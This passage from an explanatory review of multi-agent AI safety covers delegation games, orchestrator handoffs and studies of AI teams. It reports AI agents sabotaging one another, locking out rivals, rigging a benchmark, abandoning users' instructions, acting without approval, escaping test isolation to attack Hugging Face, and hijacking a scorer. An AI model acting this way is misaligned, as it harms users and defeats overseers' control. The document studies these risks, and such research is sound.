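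When each principal has an agent, following one person's instruction can interfere with another's. For example, two self-driving cars on the same road involve at least four parties, the two cars and their passengers. Each car has to protect its own passenger well enough to keep a customer, respect the other car, and avoid adding to a traffic jam. Critch and Krueger propose that systems learn to respect an implicit social contract, but they don't specify its terms. They also note that a principal might modify its own agent in ways that make the whole interaction unsafe, so one company's update may break an arrangement that worked before.

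Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give this situation a mathematical form. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. The model contains two sets of payoffs for the same actions, one for the agents and one for the principals. In their example, two cars choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road, and lose some of their payoff if they choose the same route. The cars' own payoffs, with the first car's listed first, are:

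| | Second car takes the autobahn | Second car takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes the autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The autobahn is a dominant strategy for both cars, so both take it and average 3. If they split up, they average 4.

Sourbut and colleagues separate four things that can go wrong:

| Measure | What it compares | How it can fail on the road |
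|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its principal's | The car prefers speed, its passenger prefers the view |
| Individual capability | An agent's result with the best and worst available to it, given the others' actions | The car miscalculates the best route |
| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with the group's average welfare | Both cars want the autobahn to themselves |
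| Collective capability | The group's welfare with what self-interested play would give and with the best possible | The cars can't arrange to split up |

To measure alignment, Sourbut and colleagues put preferences on a common scale, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged. They then measure how far an agent's preferences are from its principal's, on a scale from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. An agent that could have earned anything from 0 to 6 and earned 4.5 has an individual capability of 0.75. If two rational cars average 4 when they split up and 3 when they both take the autobahn, and they manage to split up half the time, they average 3.5 overall. This is halfway between 3 and 4, so their collective capability is 0.5.

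Sourbut and colleagues prove that each measure can take any value while the other three stay fixed. So a company can establish that every agent is aligned and competent without learning anything about how well the agents will work together. In one of their games, both agents have exactly their principals' preferences and always make their best reply, yet in the only equilibrium the principals lose almost everything they could have gained. The loss is just as large in another family of games, where the agents' preferences also become almost identical to one another.

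If every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal, and the agents are perfectly capable both individually and collectively, no principal could do better without making another worse off. But the principals' total payoff may not be the highest possible, because alignment ignores scale. Suppose option X gives two principals 10 and 0, and option Y gives them 0 and 6. If the first agent's scale is one-fifth of its principal's, X is worth only 2 and 0 to the agents, while Y is worth 0 and 6. They cooperate perfectly and choose Y, so the principals get a total of 6 instead of 10. The principals can be sure of the highest total if every agent's scale is also the same multiple of its principal's, or if all the agents have identical preferences.

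Sourbut and colleagues tested the measures on small random games, varying one measure while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment affected welfare more than capability did, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from limited observations. To estimate capability, an observer needs to see the agents working both alone and together, and tests of single agents only show them working alone.

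The model pairs each agent with its own principal, so it doesn't directly cover one person with 16 agents. It also takes the agents' preferences as given and doesn't include how an instruction would produce them.

### Orchestrators and sub-agents

A language model now often writes most of the instructions. According to *InconLens* (2026), one of the most widely used designs has a central orchestrator that breaks a user's request into smaller goals, assigns them to specialised sub-agents, tracks their progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop.

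The sub-agents usually see much less than the orchestrator. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that writes mathematics in the proof language Lean. Each sub-agent gets instructions, background notes and a set of files, but has no access to the orchestrator's conversation. Sub-agents working in parallel get different files to edit so that no two change the same part of the project, but nothing enforces this convention.

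The orchestration rules printed in *MS-Eval* (2026) require every prompt to a sub-agent to be self-contained, because a new sub-agent hasn't seen the conversation with the user. Under the same rules, the orchestrator should resume an existing sub-agent if it already has the relevant context. A new sub-agent inherits the orchestrator's tools and permissions for the task unless a configuration file sets them differently. It can therefore have permission to delete a file without having seen the user's explanation of why she needed it.

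Longer chains of delegation make it harder to tell on whose authority an agent is acting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an orchestrator that summarises a task for a sub-agent, which then calls a tool using a credential that identifies the software but not the user. Several proposed systems would narrow the authority at each step, for instance to one task or a limited time, and keep a record of the chain. The paper presents this as an idea shared by a few early sources, not a consensus. Such limits can stop a sub-agent from taking forbidden actions, but they can't restore information that the orchestrator left out of its summary.

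### What gets lost when a task is passed on

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, measured this loss on simple research questions, such as the publication years of five books. They gave the same questions to a single agent with web search and to an orchestrator without web search, which could pass each item to a sub-agent that had it. The orchestrator and the sub-agents were copies of the same model. The study covered four models from 2025 and four sets of facts, each split into facts from before and after the models' training cutoff.

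| Average accuracy | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One model without search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |

The items were independent, so the agents had almost nothing to coordinate. The drop on newer facts comes from delegating the task itself. In one case, the user asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked its sub-agent for the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent gave the song's release year, 2015, which was the wrong answer to the user's question.

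Such additions often helped with older books, because the orchestrator recognised the titles. When GPT-5 delegated the search for newer books, only 4 to 6 per cent of the details it added about the type of work were correct, compared with 63 per cent when it did the searching itself. An agent doing its own searches can also see results that contradict its assumption, whereas the orchestrator gets only the sub-agent's final answer.

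The same barrier hides failures. When a website refused access to a page, single agents answered about 73 per cent of the affected items correctly, compared with 52 to 54 per cent for systems with an orchestrator. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that this is partly because an orchestrator that receives no report of a blocked page can't suggest another source. Telling sub-agents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

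Orchestrators also misused correct answers. In one case, a sub-agent gave the right year for a novel, and the orchestrator concluded in its reasoning, "Subagent is wrong." More often, the orchestrator sent out the same task again, which happened with 8.8 per cent of correct answers about newer facts.

The effect varied between models. On recent economic growth figures, GPT-5 scored 89 per cent with a single agent and 35 per cent with forced delegation, while Qwen3 did better with forced delegation in six of eight comparisons. Delegation may also be more useful on long tasks that would overload a single agent, but these questions were too short to test that.

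Summarizing a software specification can destroy information that the programmer needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes an orchestrator that has the exact specification of the data fields a program must accept and return, and passes the coding to a sub-agent. Its instructions require relevant context but not a word-for-word copy of the specification. If its paraphrase drops a field name, the sub-agent cannot recover it. A single agent that reads the specification and writes the code needs no paraphrase.

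Losing a restriction in a handoff could be more dangerous than losing a field name. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a way to measure the loss of restrictions in tasks such as exporting customer data. One agent identifies a restriction, another writes the handoff, and a third chooses an action. An automatic score checks whether the handoff keeps five things: the order to stop, the condition to meet first, the forbidden action, the fallback, and the source of the restriction. A score of 0.6 passes this part of the test, although other checks also apply. A handoff could reach that score without naming the source, and the next agent might lack the information to decide how much weight to give the restriction.

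### Whose instruction prevails

Developers usually rank instructions by where they come from. System messages, which the operator writes, outrank a user's messages, and those outrank text that a tool returns. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tests conflicts between five sources: the operator, a configuration file in the code repository, the user, a tool result, and a note saved from an earlier session. When one message contained two conflicting lines, 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either line followed the first. That share fell by 20 to 61 per cent when the lines were in separate messages.

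This could matter a good deal for sub-agents. An orchestrator that writes a self-contained prompt may combine the operator's rule, the user's request and a line from a file. If the results carry over, their order in the prompt could determine which one the sub-agent follows. Labelling each instruction with its source and rank may be enough to solve this, provided that models respect the labels.

AI models handle ranked instructions poorly when there are many ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 853 coding and instruction-following tasks with up to 12 levels of authority. Even the leading models were right only about 40 per cent of the time. Ranks also don't settle conflicts between equals, such as when one agent asks a colleague to repair the test suite and another agent of the same rank asks it to leave the suite alone.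 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists conflicting instructions from several orchestrators as an open research question.

A team can also reach the right answer while its members ignore their instructions. In *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025), Wan, Sun and colleagues therefore scored each agent separately on whether it pursued its goal, stayed in its role, kept within its knowledge and obeyed explicit constraints. One language model wrote the scoring guide for each task, and another applied it. They found that conflicts between instructions changed the models' internal processing most in the middle layers, and they retrained only those layers in two small models.

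The scoring guide always ranks the system's instruction above the user's, so it has no general rule for disagreements between peers. Wan and colleagues' main result is a gain of 5.6 per cent on medical exam questions for a team built with AutoGen, a framework for connecting agents. They present this as better obedience to the instruction hierarchy, but it measures the accuracy of the team's answers, and they themselves warn that team scores can hide agents that break their instructions.

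## Evidence that groups of agents can be less safe than their members

A team of AI agents can produce something that a single agent running the same model would have refused to produce, even when each member's part of the work is acceptable. The most direct test is to give the same task to a single copy of a model and to a team of copies. Shen, Zhu and colleagues did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), using twelve tasks in which a better business result usually meant more harm to somebody. They define an AI organization as a team of agents with different roles that exchange messages and work towards a common goal. Unlike the players in a public-goods game, these agents had no private payoffs.

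### A consultancy and a software team

In ten of the tasks, a client asked a simulated consultancy for a business plan. Each request was modelled on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent within 18 months. The bank mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities, who refinance their loans and pay late fees. In the case behind this task, Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending.

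The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns were copies of one model with different prompts. They emailed one another over several rounds, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to imagine the team's discussion before writing.

A software team did the other two tasks. A project manager split the work among coding agents, and each coder needed a colleague's approval. One task was to write a program that picked the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories attracted more views on average. The other was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

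Shen and colleagues gave every result a business score and an ethics score, each between 0 and 1. For the software tasks, they ran the finished programs and counted views, false articles, costs and missed sepsis cases. For the consultancy, seven language models from different providers graded each proposal. The business criteria came from consulting competitions. The ethics criteria came from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, so the consultancy's ethics score measures how well a proposal fits one developer's published standards.

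The table shows how far the teams' average scores were above or below those of single agents, for two versions of Claude Opus.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

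The bank's request produced one of the widest gaps. In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent called the request predatory lending and proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health. The team proposed using zip codes to find low-income customers and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. It also proposed a compliance plan to keep regulators from looking too closely.

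Refusals account for about a fifth of the ethics gap between single agents and teams in the consultancy, because a refusal earns the top ethics mark and single agents refused more often. On the original seven-point scale, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. Human raters also saw a gap when they judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the language models gave them 0.85 and 0.42.

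### What happened to the objections

Agents in the consultancy with broad roles tended to raise concerns, while those assigned to search the web or project the finances simply did their tasks. Colleagues often did not answer the objectors' emails, and then left the objectors out of later messages. An agent working alone can end the job by refusing, but when one member of a team refuses, the director still bases the proposal on what the others sent.

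Other agents softened a colleague's harmful plan with caveats or compliance paperwork instead of rejecting it. Shen and colleagues attribute this to helpfulness training, which here made the models accommodating towards one another. They also suggest that agents may check their own work less carefully when there are reviewers, because each can assume that another is checking. Attention to the overall result is then undersupplied like a public good, although no agent gains by neglecting it.

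In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. The client had asked for less than 5 per cent of recommended articles to be false. The team's figure was 88 per cent and a single agent's was 20 per cent, so both failed, but the team did much worse. The team's list drew 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

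This looks more like a programming error than a decision to trade accuracy for views. A check on the finished program could have caught the error, but a team that chose misinformation deliberately might have ignored the check. In another run, an agent deliberately devised a strategy that maximised misinformation. Its reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway.

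Groups can also lose decisive information when ethics isn't involved. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and those favouring the right one were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running the other Claude models only 17 to 36 per cent. An agent that alone notices an ethical problem could likewise fail to persuade its group.

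Attackers can divide work among agents so that no agent sees the harm. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude break their operation into harmless-looking pieces and gave the pieces to other copies of Claude. Anderson also cites research by Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent separately fails to catch this kind of attack.

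### How far the consultancy result extends

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested for safety as an agent, the gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task but was unchanged in the news task. Better training of individual models can therefore fix a team's behaviour on some tasks but not others. Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, because its single agents also scored low on ethics. GPT-5-mini's teams were less effective than its single agents, partly because they often failed to send emails in the right format. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

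Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and found that varying the hierarchy, the roles and who could email whom didn't change the scores much. The scores depended more on the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics. However, every consultancy had the same kind of director writing the proposal. Shen and colleagues report that simple review steps didn't close the gap, and they leave dedicated monitors and organisation-wide limits to future work.

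The evidence that teams are more effective is weaker than the evidence that they are less ethical. A proposal loses points under the business criteria for "pivoting to a different, easier, or more generic or ethical problem", so when the single agent offered the bank a different plan, this raised its ethics score and lowered its business score. The software scores don't have this problem because they come from running the programs, but the ethics gap for Opus 4.1 was smaller on the software tasks, at about 0.15 compared with 0.48 on the business tasks.

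The consultancy teams also did more work than the single agent. They revised their ideas over several rounds of email, while the single agent imagined a discussion and wrote one report. Some of the gap may come from the extra rounds rather than from dividing the task. Shen and colleagues allowed for this in the software tasks by giving single agents more iterations.

The human check was also limited, because the raters were paid members of the public, each proposal had only one rater, and their scores correlated only moderately (0.57) with those of the language models. Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the study can't show how often teams act unethically in ordinary work. They claim only that, in some realistic scenarios, a model that behaves well as a single agent doesn't behave well in a team.

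### Accepting correction alone but not together

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that corrigible agents can form a group that isn't corrigible. Each agent in their model can act immediately, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would help has a reason to wait, because the person will probably veto a harmful action.

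In a simple example from an earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues, two countries' cyber-defence systems detect the same threat, and each can respond immediately or ask its government first. Each pair of payoffs lists the first system's payoff first.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
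| First switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. Each system is therefore corrigible when tested alone. When both are running, they do best if both wait, which gives each 6. But if the first expects the second to act, it gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. Both acting is therefore a second Nash equilibrium, in which each gets 3 and neither asks its government. As in Stag Hunt, the systems fail to cooperate because each thinks the other might not, so a believable promise to wait could solve the problem.

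The countries are rivals, but the same failure can occur when all the agents work for one person. In the paper's other example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager can approve or stop both. The agents and the manager all want the firm to profit. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a variance of 1 for each estimate. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and its profit is 0.4 times the first campaign's result plus 0.6 times the second's.

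Agrawal and colleagues show that an agent with normally distributed beliefs prefers to wait when

|expected gain from acting| ≤ variance of that gain / 2β

where β measures how error-prone the manager is. Here β is 1, so an agent on its own waits if its expected gain is no more than 0.5. Both agents pass this test.

If the second campaign is already running, launching the first changes the firm's profit by 0.4 × (first result − second result). The first agent expects a gain of 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so its limit for waiting is now 0.16. It launches without asking, because waiting would give the manager a chance to run only the other campaign. The second agent reasons the same way, with an expected gain of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36. In the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises, both launch without approval, although each expects a better result if both wait.

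The failure doesn't occur if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, and any number of individually corrigible agents then form a corrigible group. Agrawal and colleagues call this a knife-edge result, and give the example of two actions that are together worth 0.15 more than their sum. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would gain 0.55 by acting alongside the other, which is over the limit of 0.5. But an agent that expects 0.2 would gain only 0.35 and would still wait, so a small departure from the sum affects only agents that were already close to the limit.

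The advertising failure also depends on the manager making mistakes. If she always chose the most profitable option, asking her could never be worse than acting without asking, since she could approve whatever the agent would have done. In the model, agents choose at the same moment, can't talk and don't revise their beliefs. The result is mathematical and isn't accompanied by experiments showing how often language models reason this way.

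### Conflicting instructions in one codebase

Conflicting instructions have led real language models to fight one another. Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to convert a shared program, each into a different programming language. Each instruction was reasonable on its own, and the agents started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

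All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents shut down one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the rest or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

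More capable models were not always more peaceful before reaching a truce. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. A truce could also leave an agent's user worse off. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle the dispute by comparing how well the program ran in each language. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, with no sign that those users would have agreed.

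The experiment shows that testing one agent at a time would have missed the problem, since a lone agent has nobody to fight. It doesn't show well-behaved members forming a harmful group, because these agents misbehaved individually. Anderson distinguishes two ways a group can be less safe. Contact with others may make each agent behave worse, or the group as a whole may do worse things than its members would alone. The fight over the codebase is an example of the first, and the split between documentation and code in the news task is closer to the second.

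Agents can also harm one another without hostility. In another Anthropic experiment, agents submitting jobs to a system with limited bandwidth created a social dilemma by polling it about 30 times a second to get their work through. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents coordinating against their developer's wishes happened in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was an unreleased research model, and OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards.

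Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack.

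Some agents justified their actions by pointing to their peers. Anderson quotes one whose reasoning for continuing the attack included "peers doing it". OpenAI believes that training models to work as sub-agents under an orchestrator contributed to this deference to peers. Agents also used one another's discoveries, and Anderson thinks the attack might have failed without them. The incident is therefore good evidence that a group can give an agent abilities and excuses it would lack alone. But an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, and it might have continued without peers to cite.

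About 58 per cent of the agents on the message board joined the attack. OpenAI wasn't running a controlled experiment, so nobody knows what share of equally frustrated agents would have attempted something similar alone, with the same tasks and safeguards but no board. If that share were also 58 per cent, the board would have made the agents more effective but no more willing to attack.

The agents on the board were also an unusual group. Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, notes that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with impossible tasks. Agents generally found the board after getting stuck on such tasks and looking for another way to succeed. Anderson argues that these agents were already misbehaving to some degree, which may have made them easier to influence. This earlier misbehavior may also explain why there is no public evidence that any agent tried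 to report or stop the others.

The independent review starts too late to show how the behaviour began. Redwood Research gives the review period as 26 June to 13 July, while CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on OpenAI's findings, traces the behaviour back to May. The incident is also weak evidence about the risk from released products, because OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that its production safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe.

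### Evidence that groups add less risk

A 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggests that bad behaviour doesn't spread easily between agents. Anderson reports that the study examined how misaligned ideas pass from one agent to another and found the risk easy to mitigate at present. He adds that this may be because researchers find it hard to simulate the kinds of ideas that would spread in a real swarm. He also cites a study by Weckbecker and colleagues of misalignment spreading through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter out.

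Many agents can misbehave at once even when misbehavior doesn't spread from one to another. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 copies of a model gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. If copies respond alike to the same situation, filtering their messages won't stop them from making the same mistake.

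Groups may also be no more productive than separate agents for the same amount of computation. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a forum for sharing ideas and reviewing one another's findings. It compared them with agents that each searched an assigned section of code independently. Using Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and the independent agents found 21 while processing 6.5 million.

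The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. However, roughly half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the projects that the independent agents hadn't been told to search. Leaving those out reduces the group's rate to about five, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis. This adjusted comparison excludes one advantage of letting the group coordinate, which is that it could choose where to look.

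This result concerns skill at finding flaws, not willingness to misuse them. Even with equal output per token, a group can be more dangerous because its members work in parallel and can do more before defenders respond. Testing independent agents also wouldn't show which flaws a group would find, since only 12 of the 266 flaws the group found were among the 21 found by the independent agents.

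## The research agendas on multi-agent safety

Several years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers began listing the problems that groups of agents might cause. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a field of research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Critch and Krueger, who published their proposals on instruction the same year, started from people who want AI systems to carry out their wishes. Dafoe and colleagues instead took each agent's preferences as given and asked how agents with different preferences could do better together. They described alignment, getting an AI system to act on its principal's values and preferences, as a vertical problem with a clear principal at the top, and cooperation as a horizontal problem among several principals whose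 preferences all count.

### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues divide the work into four capabilities, which they illustrate with self-driving cars:

- Understanding other agents. A car needs to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- Communication. A car that spots debris on the road should be able to warn the cars behind it.
- Commitment. A driver might let another car cut in if that car could guarantee that it would keep moving across and not stay in the lane.
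- Institutions, the rules and norms that shape how a whole population behaves. A congestion charge is one example.

Better understanding and communication can't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is a dominant strategy. But if one player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other player's best choice is to cooperate.

Larger groups need more than one such promise. In the four-agent linear game, suppose one agent binds itself to contribute its 10 units if the other three all do. If two of those three contribute, the third gets 16 by joining them and 18 by holding back, so it free-rides. Now suppose two agents bind themselves to contribute if both the others do. If one unbound agent contributes, the other gets 16 by contributing too and 14 by holding back, so full contribution is an equilibrium. But if each unbound agent expects the other to hold back, neither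 will contribute. If three agents bind themselves to contribute when the fourth does, the fourth gets 16 by contributing and 10 by holding back, so it contributes.

Some US states have made promises of this kind, committing to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

### Three ways to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts from failures instead of capabilities, and sorts them by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal.

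Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in only 2. Either convention works if everyone follows it, so testing each model among drivers who follow the same convention would not have revealed the problem.

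Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. This definition is much wider than the everyday one. It covers wars and lawsuits, but also the four agents that each keep their 10 units when they could each have had 16. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

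Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as price-fixing. After German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude. The evidence is indirect because nobody observed an agreement, but an algorithm can learn that high prices are profitable without communicating with its rival.

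The distinction between miscoordination, conflict and collusion matters for deciding what to work on. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing a goal that harms others.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues then describe seven conditions that can lead to these failures. The examples in the table are theirs.

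| Risk factor | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't | A trading agent that learned to maximise profit manipulated a financial benchmark and misled other traders | Experiment |
| Network effects: connections between agents spread or magnify small changes | GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, and its accuracy on questions about their original content fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite | Experiment |
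| Selection pressures: training and users' choices favour some behaviour over other behaviour | When later agents could inherit successful strategies, Claude agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined | Experiment |
| Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to one another set off feedback loops | The US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes in 2010, and trading algorithms contributed to the fall | Real event |
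| Commitment and trust: agents can't make believable promises, or make promises they can't undo | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system would have launched nuclear weapons automatically if the country's leaders were incapacitated | Real system |
| Emergent agency: a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has | Moderation bots that each filter posts or increase engagement could together shift users' political views | Hypothetical |
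| Multi-agent security: groups create new ways to attack and new targets | A strong model with safeguards and a weaker one without them produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts together, compared with under 3% for either alone | Experiment |

Many of these experiments used models that are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Hammond and colleagues also warn that the factors overlap. The 2010 crash, for instance, involved network effects as well as feedback loops.

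Emergent agency had the weakest support. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced agents had shown it, or in which it posed an obvious risk. The attack on Hugging Face may now be such a case. But it is better evidence of a new ability than of a new goal, because many of the agents were misbehaving before they found the message board.

### Aligning each agent

Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems isn't enough to make a group safe. Even capable agents that serve their principals faithfully and have almost identical objectives can produce disastrous results together. Their argument rests partly on Sourbut and colleagues' proof that individual alignment and collective success can vary independently. The driving experiment shows the same problem with real models, neither of which needed a bad goal to block the ambulance.

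The claim depends partly on what alignment means. Hammond and colleagues use it to mean serving a principal, but some writers use it to mean doing what is good. An agent aligned in the second sense would avoid some conflicts because it would care about the people its principal was harming. It could still pull over to the wrong side of the road, so the argument from miscoordination holds under either meaning.

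The mathematics shows that groups of aligned agents can fail badly, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Training individual models better can also help a group, as it did in Shen and colleagues' consultancy, where the gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5.

Hammond and colleagues also argue that multi-agent risks matter to a developer who wants to make just one system safe, because many safety methods use a second AI system to check the first. These methods fail if the two systems work together or if the first can manipulate the second. To test for manipulation, they trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on made-up documents that mentioned how certain phrases can hijack a language model, then asked it to write film reviews that would get high scores. It tried to hijack the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when the supposed scorer was another language model,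 and never when it was a person. The documents supplied the technique, so the result doesn't show that a model would invent the attack, but the model used it without being told to.

### Security and marketplaces

Multi-agent security has also become a separate research programme, which Hammond and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper by Christian Schroeder de Witt and others. Unlike cooperative AI, it assumes that somebody may be trying to do harm. Offering a bonus for good behaviour is unlikely to stop an attacker who expects to gain more by breaking in. The proposed defences therefore include limiting what agents can reach, isolating them from one another, keeping logs that reveal tampering, and testing whole groups against hostile agents. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of security tests only for individual systems.

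Isolation can fail, as it did with OpenAI's agents. Shared logs and identities also create a new target for attackers, and extensive monitoring can expose the private business of the agents' principals. Hammond and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that would let an outsider verify an agent's behaviour without seeing all its data, but these methods still need to be adapted to large networks of agents.

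Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Australian government published on 10 August 2026, ask who has the authority to fix each problem. They distinguish three situations:

- Singular governance: one organisation runs all the agents and can change any of them.
- Federated governance: several organisations use a shared platform or marketplace and accept its rules, but each controls only its own agents.
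- Open environments: agents meet on the public internet, where no central authority sets the rules.

A company can be wrong about whether it controls all the agents its system will deal with. If it builds an assistant for human customers, a customer may send an AI agent instead, and rules that worked inside the company may not bind that agent.

Within one organisation, many of the remedies are ways of giving agents better instructions. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes a short note to a booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent would see the blanks and ask about them, and neither agent would need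 a reward for this to work.

Incentives matter more in a governed marketplace, where Reid and colleagues expect new failures to come from organisations with different interests. The operator of such a marketplace could provide much of what a payment rule requires, such as an account from which to collect a pivotal charge and a register that stops one company from posing as several. But an AI agent can disappear as easily as it appeared, and Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal or liability doesn't deter it. The charge would have to fall on a person or company that will still exist when payment is due.

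There is little experience with such marketplaces so far. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few were deliberately connecting agents, apart from coding systems that start their own helpers. The consultations weren't a representative survey, but they suggest that the rules for federated systems are well ahead of everyday practice. The report makes no policy recommendations and leaves each organisation to decide which controls are worthwhile.

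### Tasks for incentive design

The agendas give incentive design a larger role when the agents' interests diverge more. The table separates what researchers have tried from what they have only proposed, and it includes evidence from the experiments in earlier sections.

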